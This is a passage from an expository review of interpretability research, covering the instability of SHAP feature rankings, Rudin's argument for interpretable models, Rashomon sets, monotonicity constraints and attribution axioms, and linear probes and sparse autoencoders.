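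A random forest trains its trees independently, each on a random resample of the data, so the feature one tree uses doesn't affect the next tree. If each of 100 trees is equally likely to use x₁ or x₂, each feature gets about 50 trees, give or take 5. With 10,000 trees, each gets about 5,000, give or take 50, so the credit is almost even. But all the resamples come from the same records. If x₁ happens to predict slightly better in those records, most trees may use it, and adding more trees won't even out the credit.

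### Why a ranking cannot be faithful, stable and total

Caraker and colleagues prove that some of this disagreement is unavoidable. They consider rankings of features by overall importance, measured, for example, by the average size of each feature's SHAP values. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first is more important in that model. It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce. It is total if it orders every pair of features, without ties.

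Suppose one model gives income more importance than savings, and another does the opposite. A total ranking has to put one feature first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it puts income first for both models, which is unfaithful to the second. A total ranking therefore cannot be both stable and faithful to both models.

This argument shows that one ranking cannot match two models with different feature rankings. It doesn't depend on correlation or on SHAP, and Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is deliberately simple. The important premise is that training produces such pairs of models, which they support with a symmetry argument. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model gives another model with the same expected accuracy but the two features ranked in the opposite order. If the training algorithm also treats the features alike,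 training produces each order half the time.

Real features are seldom exactly interchangeable, and correlation alone doesn't make their importance ranking unstable. In a breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance, and their order changed between training runs 48 percent of the time. In LendingClub loan records, the applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and their order never changed. The paper's statement that ranking correlated features "reduces to a coin flip" therefore applies only to features that are also about equally important.

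*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves a separate limit that concerns a single fixed model, so it would apply even if retraining never changed an applicant's SHAP values.

### How strongly boosting favors the first feature

To estimate the size of the effect in boosting, Caraker and colleagues make two assumptions. One is that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it. The other comes from the fact that once a model knows x₁, only a share 1 − ρ² of the variance of x₂ is new information. They assume that, out of T splits, the first feature gets T/(2 − ρ²) and the second gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). The ratio of their importance is then

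1/(1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.9, the first feature gets 84 of 100 splits and the second gets 16, a ratio of 5.3. But the ratios measured on simulated data were much smaller.

| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula 1/(1 − ρ²) | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Measured, one split per tree | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Measured, depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Measured, depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
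| Measured, depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Corrected formula, α = 0.6 | 1.06 | 1.42 | 1.95 | 2.18 |

Their explanation is that a single split only separates high values from low ones. For a feature that follows a bell curve, the split captures at most 2/π (about 64 percent) of the variance, so the first tree can't remove the whole shared signal. They correct the formula to 1/(1 − αρ²), with α = 0.60 fitting best for one-split trees.

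The correction also changes the conclusion. The original ratio grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1, but the corrected ratio never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. For trees of depth 10, most of the imbalance is already present at ρ = 0.3, so correlation can't be its main cause. Trees of depth 3 show little imbalance at any correlation, probably because each tree can use several of the correlated features.

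### How often rankings change in practice

Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 boosted models on each of 77 public datasets. In 71 datasets, at least one pair of features had a correlation above 0.5. In 52 of the 77 datasets (68 percent), more than 10 percent of the models disagreed with the majority about the order of at least one such pair. This happened in 35 percent of datasets with fewer than 20 features and in 93 percent of those with more.

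They introduce the result by saying that the most important feature changes in 68 percent of datasets, but the survey counted any dataset with at least one unstable pair of features, even if neither feature mattered much. They also call 68 percent a lower bound, because 20 models often fail to reveal a pair whose true rate of disagreement is 10 percent. But chance can also inflate the figure. A pair with a true rate of 5 percent has a 7.5 percent chance of crossing the threshold, so among ten such independent pairs, at least one would cross it more than half the time.

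In their simulation of loan refusals, the models used five correlated income features, including salary and bonus. For 43 percent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason given for the refusal would have depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

Most of this instability seems to come from the models rather than the explainer. On the breast cancer data, rerunning KernelSHAP on one neural network with different background samples made 11 percent of feature pairs unstable, while training 20 networks made 87 percent of pairs unstable.

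### Averaging over models and its price

The proposed remedy, DASH, trains M models independently and averages each feature's importance over them. Let Δ be the true difference in importance between two features, and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. Getting their order right 95 percent of the time takes about

M = 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

models. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the two measures of cell nuclei, Δ is only 0.15σ, so it takes about 120. If the features are equally important, Δ is 0 and no number of models is enough. The right answer is then a tie, so the ranking is no longer total. In practice two averages are almost never exactly equal, so Caraker and colleagues report a tie when the difference is less than 1.96 standard errors.

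In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the rate of order changes from 18.7 to 3.7 percent. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* reports that averaging raised a stability score from 0.34 to 0.93 on the breast cancer data, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 on the California housing data.

Caraker and colleagues found that the order of the two nuclear measurements completely stopped changing when they averaged 50 models, but this result is probably an artifact. They had trained only 50 models, so unless they sampled with replacement, every average used the same 50. Their own theory predicts that averages of 50 models will give the wrong order about 14 percent of the time.

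Averaging can also make an explanation less faithful to the model in use. SHAP values add up across models, so the average of 25 models' SHAP values for a prediction explains a combined model that averages their 25 outputs. If a lender uses only one of the 25, the averaged values explain a model it doesn't use. For debugging a particular model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

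Breiman suggested resolving the Rashomon effect by combining many good models. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) objects that this may only shift the ambiguity from single models to combinations of models, because many different combinations can also fit the data well. Averaged explanations have the same problem. For example, averaging over 25 lasso models and averaging over 25 random forests might each give a stable feature ranking, but the two rankings could differ.

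Another option, suggested by Gnasso, is to give each group of correlated features a single number. In the linear example with a correlation of 0.9, the difference between the two weights can be anything from −1 to 1, but their sum has to be between 1.77 and 2.23. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while attributions to groups can succeed. However, an applicant can't tell from a group's number which feature to change.

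### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

If several models are equally accurate, a lender could choose one that people can understand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for choosing such a model when the decisions are important.

Her first premise is that every explanation of a black box is wrong in some cases. An explanation that matched the model in every case would equal the model, so the model would already be interpretable. Her second premise is that users can't tell which cases those are. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, users don't know which tenth of its explanations are wrong.

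A surrogate can also reproduce a model's output while using different features. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate based on race might predict the scores of a model that does not use race. Rudin suspects that this happened when the news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

An interpretable model avoids these problems because it is its own explanation. Rudin argues that it doesn't have to be less accurate either. Limited data usually allow many accurate models that make different predictions, called the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains some functions that a simpler function can approximate well, and therefore a model that is both simple and accurate. She proposes considering a ban on deploying black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally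 accurate interpretable model exists.

Rudin's main example is a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offenses. On the Broward County data, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. CORELS, the algorithm that found the list, minimizes the share of errors plus λ times the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. She also reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes in a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by FICO.

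The first premise is most convincing for a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole model. It doesn't apply to narrower claims, such as "the model would have approved you if your income had been $50,000", which can be entirely true without reproducing the model. Rudin also infers that users who can't trust the explanation can't trust the black box, but a prediction can be correct even when its explanation is wrong.

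The premise about the Rashomon set is a conjecture about typical data. Suppose an outcome depends on whether the number of "yes" answers to ten questions is odd or even. Many different neural networks could learn this rule, but a decision tree would need 1,024 leaves. In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), Grote defends interpretable models in medicine but concludes that the case against a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is empirical, so new black boxes could overturn it. Grote also doubts that simple models such as decision trees can replace deep networks for medical images. Kruschel and colleagues' 2026 comparison supports Rudin for tabular data, where additive models were competitive with black boxes.

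### Replies to Rudin

In *Position*, a 2024 defense of explaining black boxes, Oh accepts that the explanations are approximations but argues that they can support scientific knowledge if researchers state their limits and test them. People already rely on experts whose accounts of their own reasoning are often reconstructions after the fact. A scientist can treat an attribution as a hypothesis about a disease and test it in an experiment. The experiment could also reveal that the model relied on the wrong one of two correlated features.

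This reply works better for science than for the decisions that concern Rudin, because a refused loan applicant usually can't run experiments on the lender's model. And because Oh excludes explainers that do no better than chance, someone first has to show that a given explainer does better than chance.

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that explainers have repeatedly failed tests of faithfulness, and that so have some models whose designers call them interpretable. Attention weights, for example, show how much a language network draws on the internal representation at each position in a text. They may not show how important the word at that position is, as readers often assume, because earlier layers may already have mixed in information from other words. Rudin's claim that a model explains itself holds for a list of three rules, where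 a reader can see the whole computation, but it needs testing for a network in which only one part is readable.

A large Rashomon set makes it more likely that a simple, accurate model exists, but it may also contain several simple models that contradict each other. Rudin acknowledges that a small change in the data may produce a completely different model with similar accuracy. She sees an advantage in this because experts can choose the model that makes the most sense to them. But someone who sees only the chosen model may mistake its rules for facts about borrowers, even though a rule list with other features would have predicted just as well.

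### Examining all the good models

One way to check for such alternatives is to compute the whole Rashomon set. While CORELS searches for the single best rule list, *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for listing every sparse tree whose combined score for error and size is within a chosen margin of the best.

Additive models can't be listed one by one because their curves vary continuously. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) approximates the set of good models with ellipsoids, one for each choice of features. In the linear example, the good weights form an ellipse that is long in the direction where one weight rises as the other falls, and short in the direction where both rise together.

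Once the Rashomon set is known, a feature's importance can be given as a range instead of a single score. Model reliance measures how much a model's predictive power depends on a feature, and model class reliance gives the lowest and highest model reliance across the set. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) orders two features only when every model in the set ranks them the same way, so some pairs are left unordered.

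These ranges can also be unstable. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows that resampling a dataset of 124 cases changes both the number of good models and the range of a feature's importance. It proposes computing the Rashomon set for many resamples and reporting the distribution of importance over all of them.

The result still depends on the class of models. A feature may be essential to every good sparse tree but unnecessary in an equally accurate additive model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) notes that anyone who uses these methods to learn about the world hopes that some of the good models reflect the process that generated the data.

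## Monotonicity in models and in explanations

When many models fit the data equally well, people can use outside knowledge to choose among them. Often they know only the direction of an input's effect. A lender may not know how much one more late payment raises the risk of default, but expects that it doesn't lower the risk. If a model is constrained to be monotone in late payments, adding one never lowers its predicted risk when the other inputs stay the same, even where the data show the opposite trend.

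### One feature, or two compared

A model is monotone in a feature if raising that feature never lowers the output while the other features stay fixed:

f(xᵢ + c, other features) ≥ f(xᵢ, other features) for every c > 0

The output may stay the same, and the condition must hold for all values of the other features. For a feature that should lower the output, such as income in a model of default risk, the inequality is reversed.

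Pairwise monotonicity compares two features. Suppose x₁ counts payments more than 60 days late and x₂ counts payments 30 to 59 days late. One more of the longer delays should raise the predicted risk at least as much as one more of the shorter ones:

f(x₁ + c, x₂) ≥ f(x₁, x₂ + c)

Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, call this strong pairwise monotonicity if it holds for all values of x₁ and x₂, and weak pairwise monotonicity if it must hold only when x₁ = x₂. Their example of the weak kind compares late payments from the past two years with older ones. If an applicant has equally many of both, another recent one should count for more than another older one. But for someone with five recent late payments and no older ones, a sixth recent one might add less risk than a first older one.

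Strong pairwise monotonicity can conflict with additivity. In an example from Chen and Ye, no applicant in the data has exactly one late payment of each kind, and an additive model matches the true risk of all other applicants.

| Over 60 days late | 30 to 59 days late | True risk | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
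| 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Under the additive model, an applicant with one late payment of each kind could lower their predicted risk from 0.50 to 0.40 by letting the shorter delay run past 60 days. Comparing the additive model's accuracy with that of a model with interactions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the data contain no such applicant.

In an additive model, strong pairwise monotonicity requires the curve for long delays to be at least as steep everywhere as the curve for short delays is at its steepest point. If the effect of long delays eventually levels off completely, the curve for short delays must be flat everywhere. Chen and Ye therefore model such features together in one function.

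### How models enforce monotonicity

In logistic regression, a non-negative weight on a feature is enough to ensure that the predicted probability never falls as the feature increases. Boosting software can enforce monotonicity while it builds each tree. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, describes this practice as increasingly standard in credit scoring.

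The oldest way to make a neural network monotonic is to allow only non-negative weights and increasing activation functions. Each layer is then increasing, and so is the whole network. But if the activation functions are also convex, as ReLU is, the network can produce only convex functions, so it can't represent a risk that rises quickly and then levels off. Newer designs avoid this by mixing different activation functions.

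A lattice stores the model's outputs at the points of a grid and interpolates between them. It is monotone in a feature if the stored values never fall as that feature increases, a condition that can be written as a simple set of inequalities. However, even with two grid points per feature, a single lattice over 20 features needs about a million stored values, so larger models combine several small lattices.

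Certified networks start with ordinary training. A solver then searches for any input at which the output falls as the feature rises, and the network is certified only if the solver proves that no such input exists. Chen and Ye instead penalize slopes with the wrong sign during training, which is more flexible but only discourages violations. Tan notes that the remaining violations depend on the input and are difficult to audit.

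Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, build the constraint into a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which has a learned curve on each connection that a person can plot. Each curve is a spline, and it rises everywhere if each of its coefficients is larger than the one before. The network learns unrestricted numbers ω and calculates the coefficients γ from them:

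γ₁ = ω₁ and γₖ = γₖ₋₁ + exp(ωₖ)

An exponential is always positive, so the coefficients are in the right order whatever values training produces. The weights on the curves are exponentials too.

Krasnov and colleagues also prove a bound on how many extra features a monotone network needs. Their theorem covers networks that convert each case into N internal features so that similar cases form ball-shaped groups. If k of these features aren't monotone, some monotone network can separate the same cases into the same groups with N + k features, which is at most 2N. The proof splits each non-monotone feature into an increasing part and a decreasing part. For example, between −1 and 1, x² equals (x² + 2x) − 2x. Both x² + 2x and 2x increase over this range, so a monotone network can output these two features instead of x².

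The theorem guarantees that such a network exists, but not that training will find it. In experiments on images of digits and measurements of dry beans, an unconstrained network's accuracy fell between that of a monotone network with the same number of features and that of one with twice as many.

The factor of two applies to internal features, not to a final score. Recovering x² from the two monotone features requires a subtraction, which a monotone model can't perform. If the true risk falls and then rises as a feature increases, no monotone score can reproduce it, however large the network.

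### What the guarantee covers

A monotone architecture fixes the direction of an effect for every possible input, including inputs far from the training data. It rules out functions such as x + 0.5·sin(20x) and 4x − 3x², whose slopes change sign. An applicant can therefore be sure, without an explainer, that more income won't hurt. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't reliably determine the direction of an effect for models in general.

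The guarantee doesn't specify the size of the effect. A constant function is monotone, and a score that changes in steps may not change at all after a small raise. A monotone model can also include interactions between features. For example, x₁·x₂ is monotone in both features when they are positive. If income and debt rise together, they have opposite effects on the score, and the applicant can't tell from monotonicity alone which effect will be larger.

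The guarantee also applies to the model's inputs, which may not match the quantities people care about. Suppose a model is increasing in both the number of late payments and their average length. An extra payment that is 35 days late raises the number but may lower the average, so the predicted risk can fall. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (Abbas, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a study of bladder cancer, left out features that combined tumor stage with other information, because the model could have used them to bypass the constraint on stage.

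### Whether explanations preserve it

One might expect a monotone model to have monotone attributions. Dangxing Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, turned this expectation into axioms and tested whether Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value with a fixed baseline satisfy them. In the table, "per unit" means divided by the feature's distance from its baseline.

| Axiom | Requirement for a suitably monotone model | Integrated Gradients | Baseline Shapley value |
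|---|---|---|---|
| Demand individual monotonicity | Raising a feature doesn't lower its attribution | Fails | Holds |
| Average individual monotonicity | A feature above its baseline doesn't get a negative attribution | Holds | Holds |
| Average weak pairwise monotonicity | The more important of two features with equal values gets at least as much per unit | Holds | Holds |
| Average strong pairwise monotonicity | The more important feature gets at least as much per unit, whatever the values | Holds | Fails |

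The first axiom comes from research on sharing costs, and Sundararajan and Najmi used it to single out the baseline Shapley value. The Shapley value satisfies this axiom because raising x₁ affects only the outputs with x₁ on, and in a monotone model it can't lower them, so none of the differences that the Shapley value averages can shrink.

Integrated Gradients fails the axiom for the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂/(x₁ + x₂), which increases in both features when they are positive. The baseline is (0, 0), with an output of 0.

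| | At (1, 1) | At (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Integrated Gradients for x₁ | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Integrated Gradients for x₂ | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| Baseline Shapley value of x₁ | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Baseline Shapley value of x₂ | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Only x₁ changed, and the output rose, but Integrated Gradients lowers the attribution of x₁. The slope in x₁ is x₂²/(x₁ + x₂)². On the straight path from the baseline to (1, 1), this is 1/4 everywhere. On the path to (3, 1), x₁ is always three times as large as x₂, and the slope is 1/16. Multiplying by the distance of 3 gives an attribution of 3/16, or 0.1875. Raising x₁ moves the whole path into a region where x₁ has less effect. The Shapley value doesn't use this path. It always splits the output equally between the two features, because either feature alone gives an output of 0.

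Integrated Gradients does satisfy the second axiom, because an average of non-negative slopes can't be negative. Chen derives the same result for the Shapley value from the first axiom. The derivation also requires that a feature equal to its baseline get zero attribution, which is true of the Shapley value but doesn't follow from the axiom.

The results for weak pairwise monotonicity require both features to have the same baseline value. Chen's example is f = 4.5x₁ − x₁² + 4x₂ − x₂² at (2, 2), for features between 0 and 2. With a baseline of (0, 0), both methods give (5, 4), so the more important x₁ gets more per unit. With a baseline of (1, 0), they give (1.5, 4), so x₁ gets 1.5 per unit and x₂ gets 2. The second baseline leaves out the low values of x₁, where x₁ has its strongest effect.

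### When one delay seems to count for less than another

Strong pairwise monotonicity reverses the ranking of the two methods. Chen's example is f(x₁, x₂) = ln(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂), where x₁ could count long delays and x₂ short ones. The slope in x₁ is always 10/9 times the slope in x₂. The attributions below are for an applicant with four long delays and one short one, with a baseline of zero.

| | x₁ (four long delays) | x₂ (one short delay) | x₁ per delay |
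|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 3.19 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Baseline Shapley value | 2.66 | 1.25 | 0.67 |

Integrated Gradients necessarily gives more to each long delay than to the short one, because it averages both slopes over the same path. The Shapley value gives almost twice as much to the short delay as to each long one. It switches on all four long delays at once, and they raise the output by less than four times as much as one would, because the function flattens out. Chen warns that customers could conclude that long delays matter less.

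The four long delays together get a larger attribution than the short one, and the order reverses only if a customer divides by the number of delays. *Explaining Risks* (Chen, 2025) states a pairwise axiom without this division, and the baseline Shapley value satisfies it. Anyone who wants the effect of a single delay can query the model. Removing one long delay lowers the output by 0.22 and removing the short one lowers it by 0.20, so the long delay correctly has the larger effect.

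Chen also argues that demand individual monotonicity, the axiom that Integrated Gradients violates, may be unnecessary. One argument uses the capped function min(0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂, 0.3). Linearity gives attributions of (0.2, 0.1) at (1, 1), where the output just reaches the cap. Chen suggests that beyond the cap, each unit of x₁ and x₂ could reasonably get equal credit. The attributions at (2, 2) would then be (0.15, 0.15), so the attribution of x₁ would fall even though x₁ increased. But this comparison doesn't show a violation of the axiom, because x₂ also changes and the axiom concerns a change in x₁ alone.

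A better argument is that the axiom mixes two questions. An attribution with a baseline of zero explains the whole change from zero, while someone who asks about an increase from 1 to 3 wants to compare those two states. Chen recommends using the earlier state as the baseline. In the first example, the baseline (1, 1) gives x₁ the entire increase of 0.25 under either method. This works if the customer asks about a change. But the axiom matters if a lender sends every customer a yearly explanation with a zero baseline, because the lender could report a smaller contribution from late payments after the customer has missed another payment. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly treats attribution axioms as ways to connect a method with practical needs, and considers no axiom absolutely necessary.

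Fewer explanation methods are suitable for text. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, note that Integrated Gradients needs derivatives, which can't be taken with respect to words, and that converting words into continuous vectors may not preserve their order from negative to positive. They prove that if a word raises the output in every context, its baseline Shapley value is positive. In a financial sentence about "strong earnings", the word "strong" accounted for 0.95 of the 0.98 total increase in sentiment.

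In 2023, Chen tried both explainers on a small neural network trained on credit data without monotonicity constraints. For one applicant, adding a second payment 30 to 59 days late lowered the predicted probability of default by 0.015. The feature's Shapley value nevertheless rose, which hid the violation. Its Integrated Gradients attribution fell, but this can also happen in a monotone model, so neither explainer could establish the violation, although comparing the model's two predictions did. Integrated Gradients was more useful for comparing features. It gave less per unit to payments over 90 days late than to those 60 to 89 days late, which can't happen in a strongly monotone model, so the network was not strongly monotone.

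### Asthma and other misleading directions

A constraint helps only if the expected direction is right for the model's purpose, and medical treatment can reverse the direction in the data. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If hospitals had used the rule to send these patients home, they would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

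The most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. Although they could have repaired the asthma effect, they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model that allowed some pairwise interactions, trained and tested on data from 14,199 patients. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest and found the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. Because each effect has its own curve, an expert can delete or redraw the asthma curve.

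A monotonicity constraint would have hidden the pattern instead. Suppose that 10 percent of patients have asthma and 5 percent of them die, compared with 11 percent of the others. If a model uses only this feature and can't let asthma lower the predicted risk, it fits best by predicting 10.4 percent for everyone. This model doesn't treat asthma as protective, so it is safer for deciding whom to admit. But it doesn't show how dangerous asthma would be without treatment, and a researcher would lose the clue that intensive care saves lives.

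Abbas and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in a trial of bladder cancer patients. The cancer returned in 45 percent of patients at the earliest stage but 28 percent at the next, probably because doctors treated advanced cases more aggressively. The researchers tested an unconstrained boosted-tree model by making one feature worse at a time. A higher stage lowered the predicted risk in 74 percent of these tests. Monotonicity constraints removed every violation and did not significantly change the AUC, which went from 0.718 to 0.723.

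They say SHAP did not reveal the reversal, but this is true only of plots that show the size of SHAP values without their direction. The signed values did reveal it, since the correlation between stage and its SHAP value was −0.85 in the unconstrained model and +0.88 in the constrained one. Even in the constrained model, SHAP values for age had the wrong direction 11 percent of the time. Raising a single feature of a monotone model can't lower that feature's exact interventional Shapley value, so these cases must come from computing or comparing SHAP values in another way.

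The constraint removed most of the effect of stage rather than reversing it, and stage fell to 17th of 18 features in importance. Abbas and colleagues consider this correct, since a protective effect that comes from treatment would disappear in a clinic that treats patients differently. That is a good reason not to use the unconstrained model to decide on treatment. But the lower recorded risk might be the better prediction for scheduling check-ups after the usual treatment.

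The unchanged AUC doesn't show that the constraint was right. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (Kriuk, 2026) proves that a monotonicity constraint can't lower the best achievable accuracy more than dropping the constrained features would, because a model that ignores a feature satisfies any monotonicity constraint on it. If other features carry nearly the same information, even a constraint in the wrong direction barely lowers that accuracy. In a test on wildfire severity, the same constraints on weather features lowered an accuracy score between 0 and 1 by 0.05 when the model also had the fire's coordinates, and by 0.35 when it didn't.

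Some unexpected directions are probably noise. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model showed a drop in risk above age 100, where there were very few patients, and it would be sensible to remove that drop with a constraint. Other cases are less clear. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) constrained a model that rated patients in the deepest coma as less at risk than patients in a somewhat lighter one. The paper describes the constraint as protection against noise, but also calls the pattern a realistic reflection of the training data. A constraint applied from the start would remove both kinds of pattern, along with any dips in risk at the blood pressures where doctors begin more aggressive treatment.

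In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) therefore advises training with all the suspect features first, examining what the model learned, and only then editing it. The original pneumonia model is right for an insurer, who needs to predict deaths under existing care, but a hospital has to repair it before using it to choose treatment.

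## Linear directions and sparse codes inside neural networks

A constraint such as monotonicity restricts how a model's output responds to its inputs, but it doesn't show what the model computes in between. Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, every token (a word or part of a word) has a list of 2,304 activations after each layer. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list. They have to assume something about how the network arranges information, and if that assumption is wrong, they can find patterns that play no part in the network's computation.

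### Concepts as directions

A list of 2,304 numbers is a point in a space with 2,304 dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, which Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, state formally, each such point is a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₕdₕ

Each direction dⱼ stands for a concept, and the weight aⱼ is the concept's strength. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activations might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "noun" and "starts with C".

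According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. This is possible because a high-dimensional space contains a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. But the weights on these directions are then no longer unique. Take three directions in a plane, each of length 1 and 120 degrees from the other two. They add up to zero, so the point d₁ is also equal to 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃. A preference for sparse codes, in which few weights differ from zero, selects the first description, but we can't confirm this choice from the activations because they are the same either way.

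### What a linear probe shows

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a property from a network's activations, such as the horizontal position of an animal in a picture. The probe computes the position as w·x + b, where x is the vector of activations and the weights w are fitted to labeled pictures. If the predictions are accurate on new pictures, researchers often conclude that the network represents the position as a direction in activation space.

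Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that the linear probe test is too easy to pass. In a wide network with random weights, each activation is a different random curved function of the input. A weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth property of the input, and training a probe means searching for such a sum. Their formal proposition covers networks in which the dot product of two inputs' activations approaches a fixed measure of similarity, called a kernel, as the width grows. A probe on such an untrained network can read any property in the kernel's family of functions with an error as small as desired.

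People often have a stronger claim in mind, which is that the network has what Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model. This means that its activations are a linear function of the properties plus a small remainder. For example, suppose a property z is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a network has the two activations z and 5z². A probe reads z perfectly from the first activation, but the second is uncorrelated with z and accounts for 87 percent of the total variance. The probe therefore misses most of the variation in this network.

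Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further diagnostics. Reverse predictivity runs the regression in the other direction and measures the share of the activations' variance that a linear function of the properties can predict:

reverse R² = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the vector of activations, z is the vector of properties, and W and μ are the best-fitting coefficients. In the two-activation example, the reverse R² is 0.13, while the ordinary (forward) R² is 1.

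Spectral concentration is the average share of variance that a linear function of the properties explains along the directions in which the activations vary most. The number of directions used equals the number of independent properties. The example has one property, and the direction of greatest variance is the second activation, so the score is 0.

Out-of-distribution generalization tests a probe under conditions that differ from its training data. The example passes this test because the first activation equals z for any value of z. A network can therefore fail two of the diagnostics and pass the third. All three are necessary conditions for a linear world model, so a low score on any of them rules out such a model, but high scores don't prove that one exists.

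The diagnostics gave the expected results in a simulation with two known properties. The network learned to compute these properties from 256 random cosine functions of them. The table shows the results for a width of 1,024.

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 |

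Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pushes the properties into directions with a lot of variance, because reading a property from a direction with little variance takes a large weight. With weight decay, two directions contained 99.57 percent of the variance. An ordinary probe does not distinguish the three networks.

### Probes on real image networks

To test trained image networks, Kutluozen and colleagues drew scenes with four people and two animals in two visual styles, and probed the networks for the 12 coordinates of the figures' positions. DINOv3-B/16, a network trained on unlabeled images, had a forward R² of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. A better-tuned probe raised the random network's score to 0.66. So at a realistic width of 768 activations, random features explained only part of the probe's success, and training made the positions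 easier to read.

Reverse R² was much lower, at 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the random one. Its ceiling is the share of variance in the 12 strongest directions, since 12 properties can't account for more than that. In one of the two styles, DINOv3 reached 35 percent of this ceiling and the random network reached 5 percent. When the researchers trained a probe on one style and tested it on the other, the average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one.

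On photographs of celebrities, trained networks reached 28 to 36 percent of the ceiling for 40 annotated attributes. On two standard sets of simple images, however, the trained network had a lower reverse R² than the random one, even though it was easier to probe. Its reverse R² was lower partly because the random network's activations varied in only a few directions. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model tested, forward R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

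The larger models may have learned the positions just as well. When a network represents thousands of things, each can account for only a small share of its variance, but the network could still rely heavily on a direction with a tiny share. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that reverse R² and spectral concentration underrate concepts that lie in such directions or on a curve. The two diagnostics show whether a set of properties dominates the activations. Testing whether the network uses a property requires an experiment that changes the activations, because neither the diagnostics nor a probe can show this.

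### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only properties for which someone has labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for concepts without labels, by learning to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z = g(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder computes a score for each entry in the dictionary, and the function g sets most of the scores to zero. The results are the latents z. The decoder multiplies each latent by its direction, a column of D, and adds them up to get the reconstruction x̂. In its standard form, training minimizes

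‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|zⱼ|

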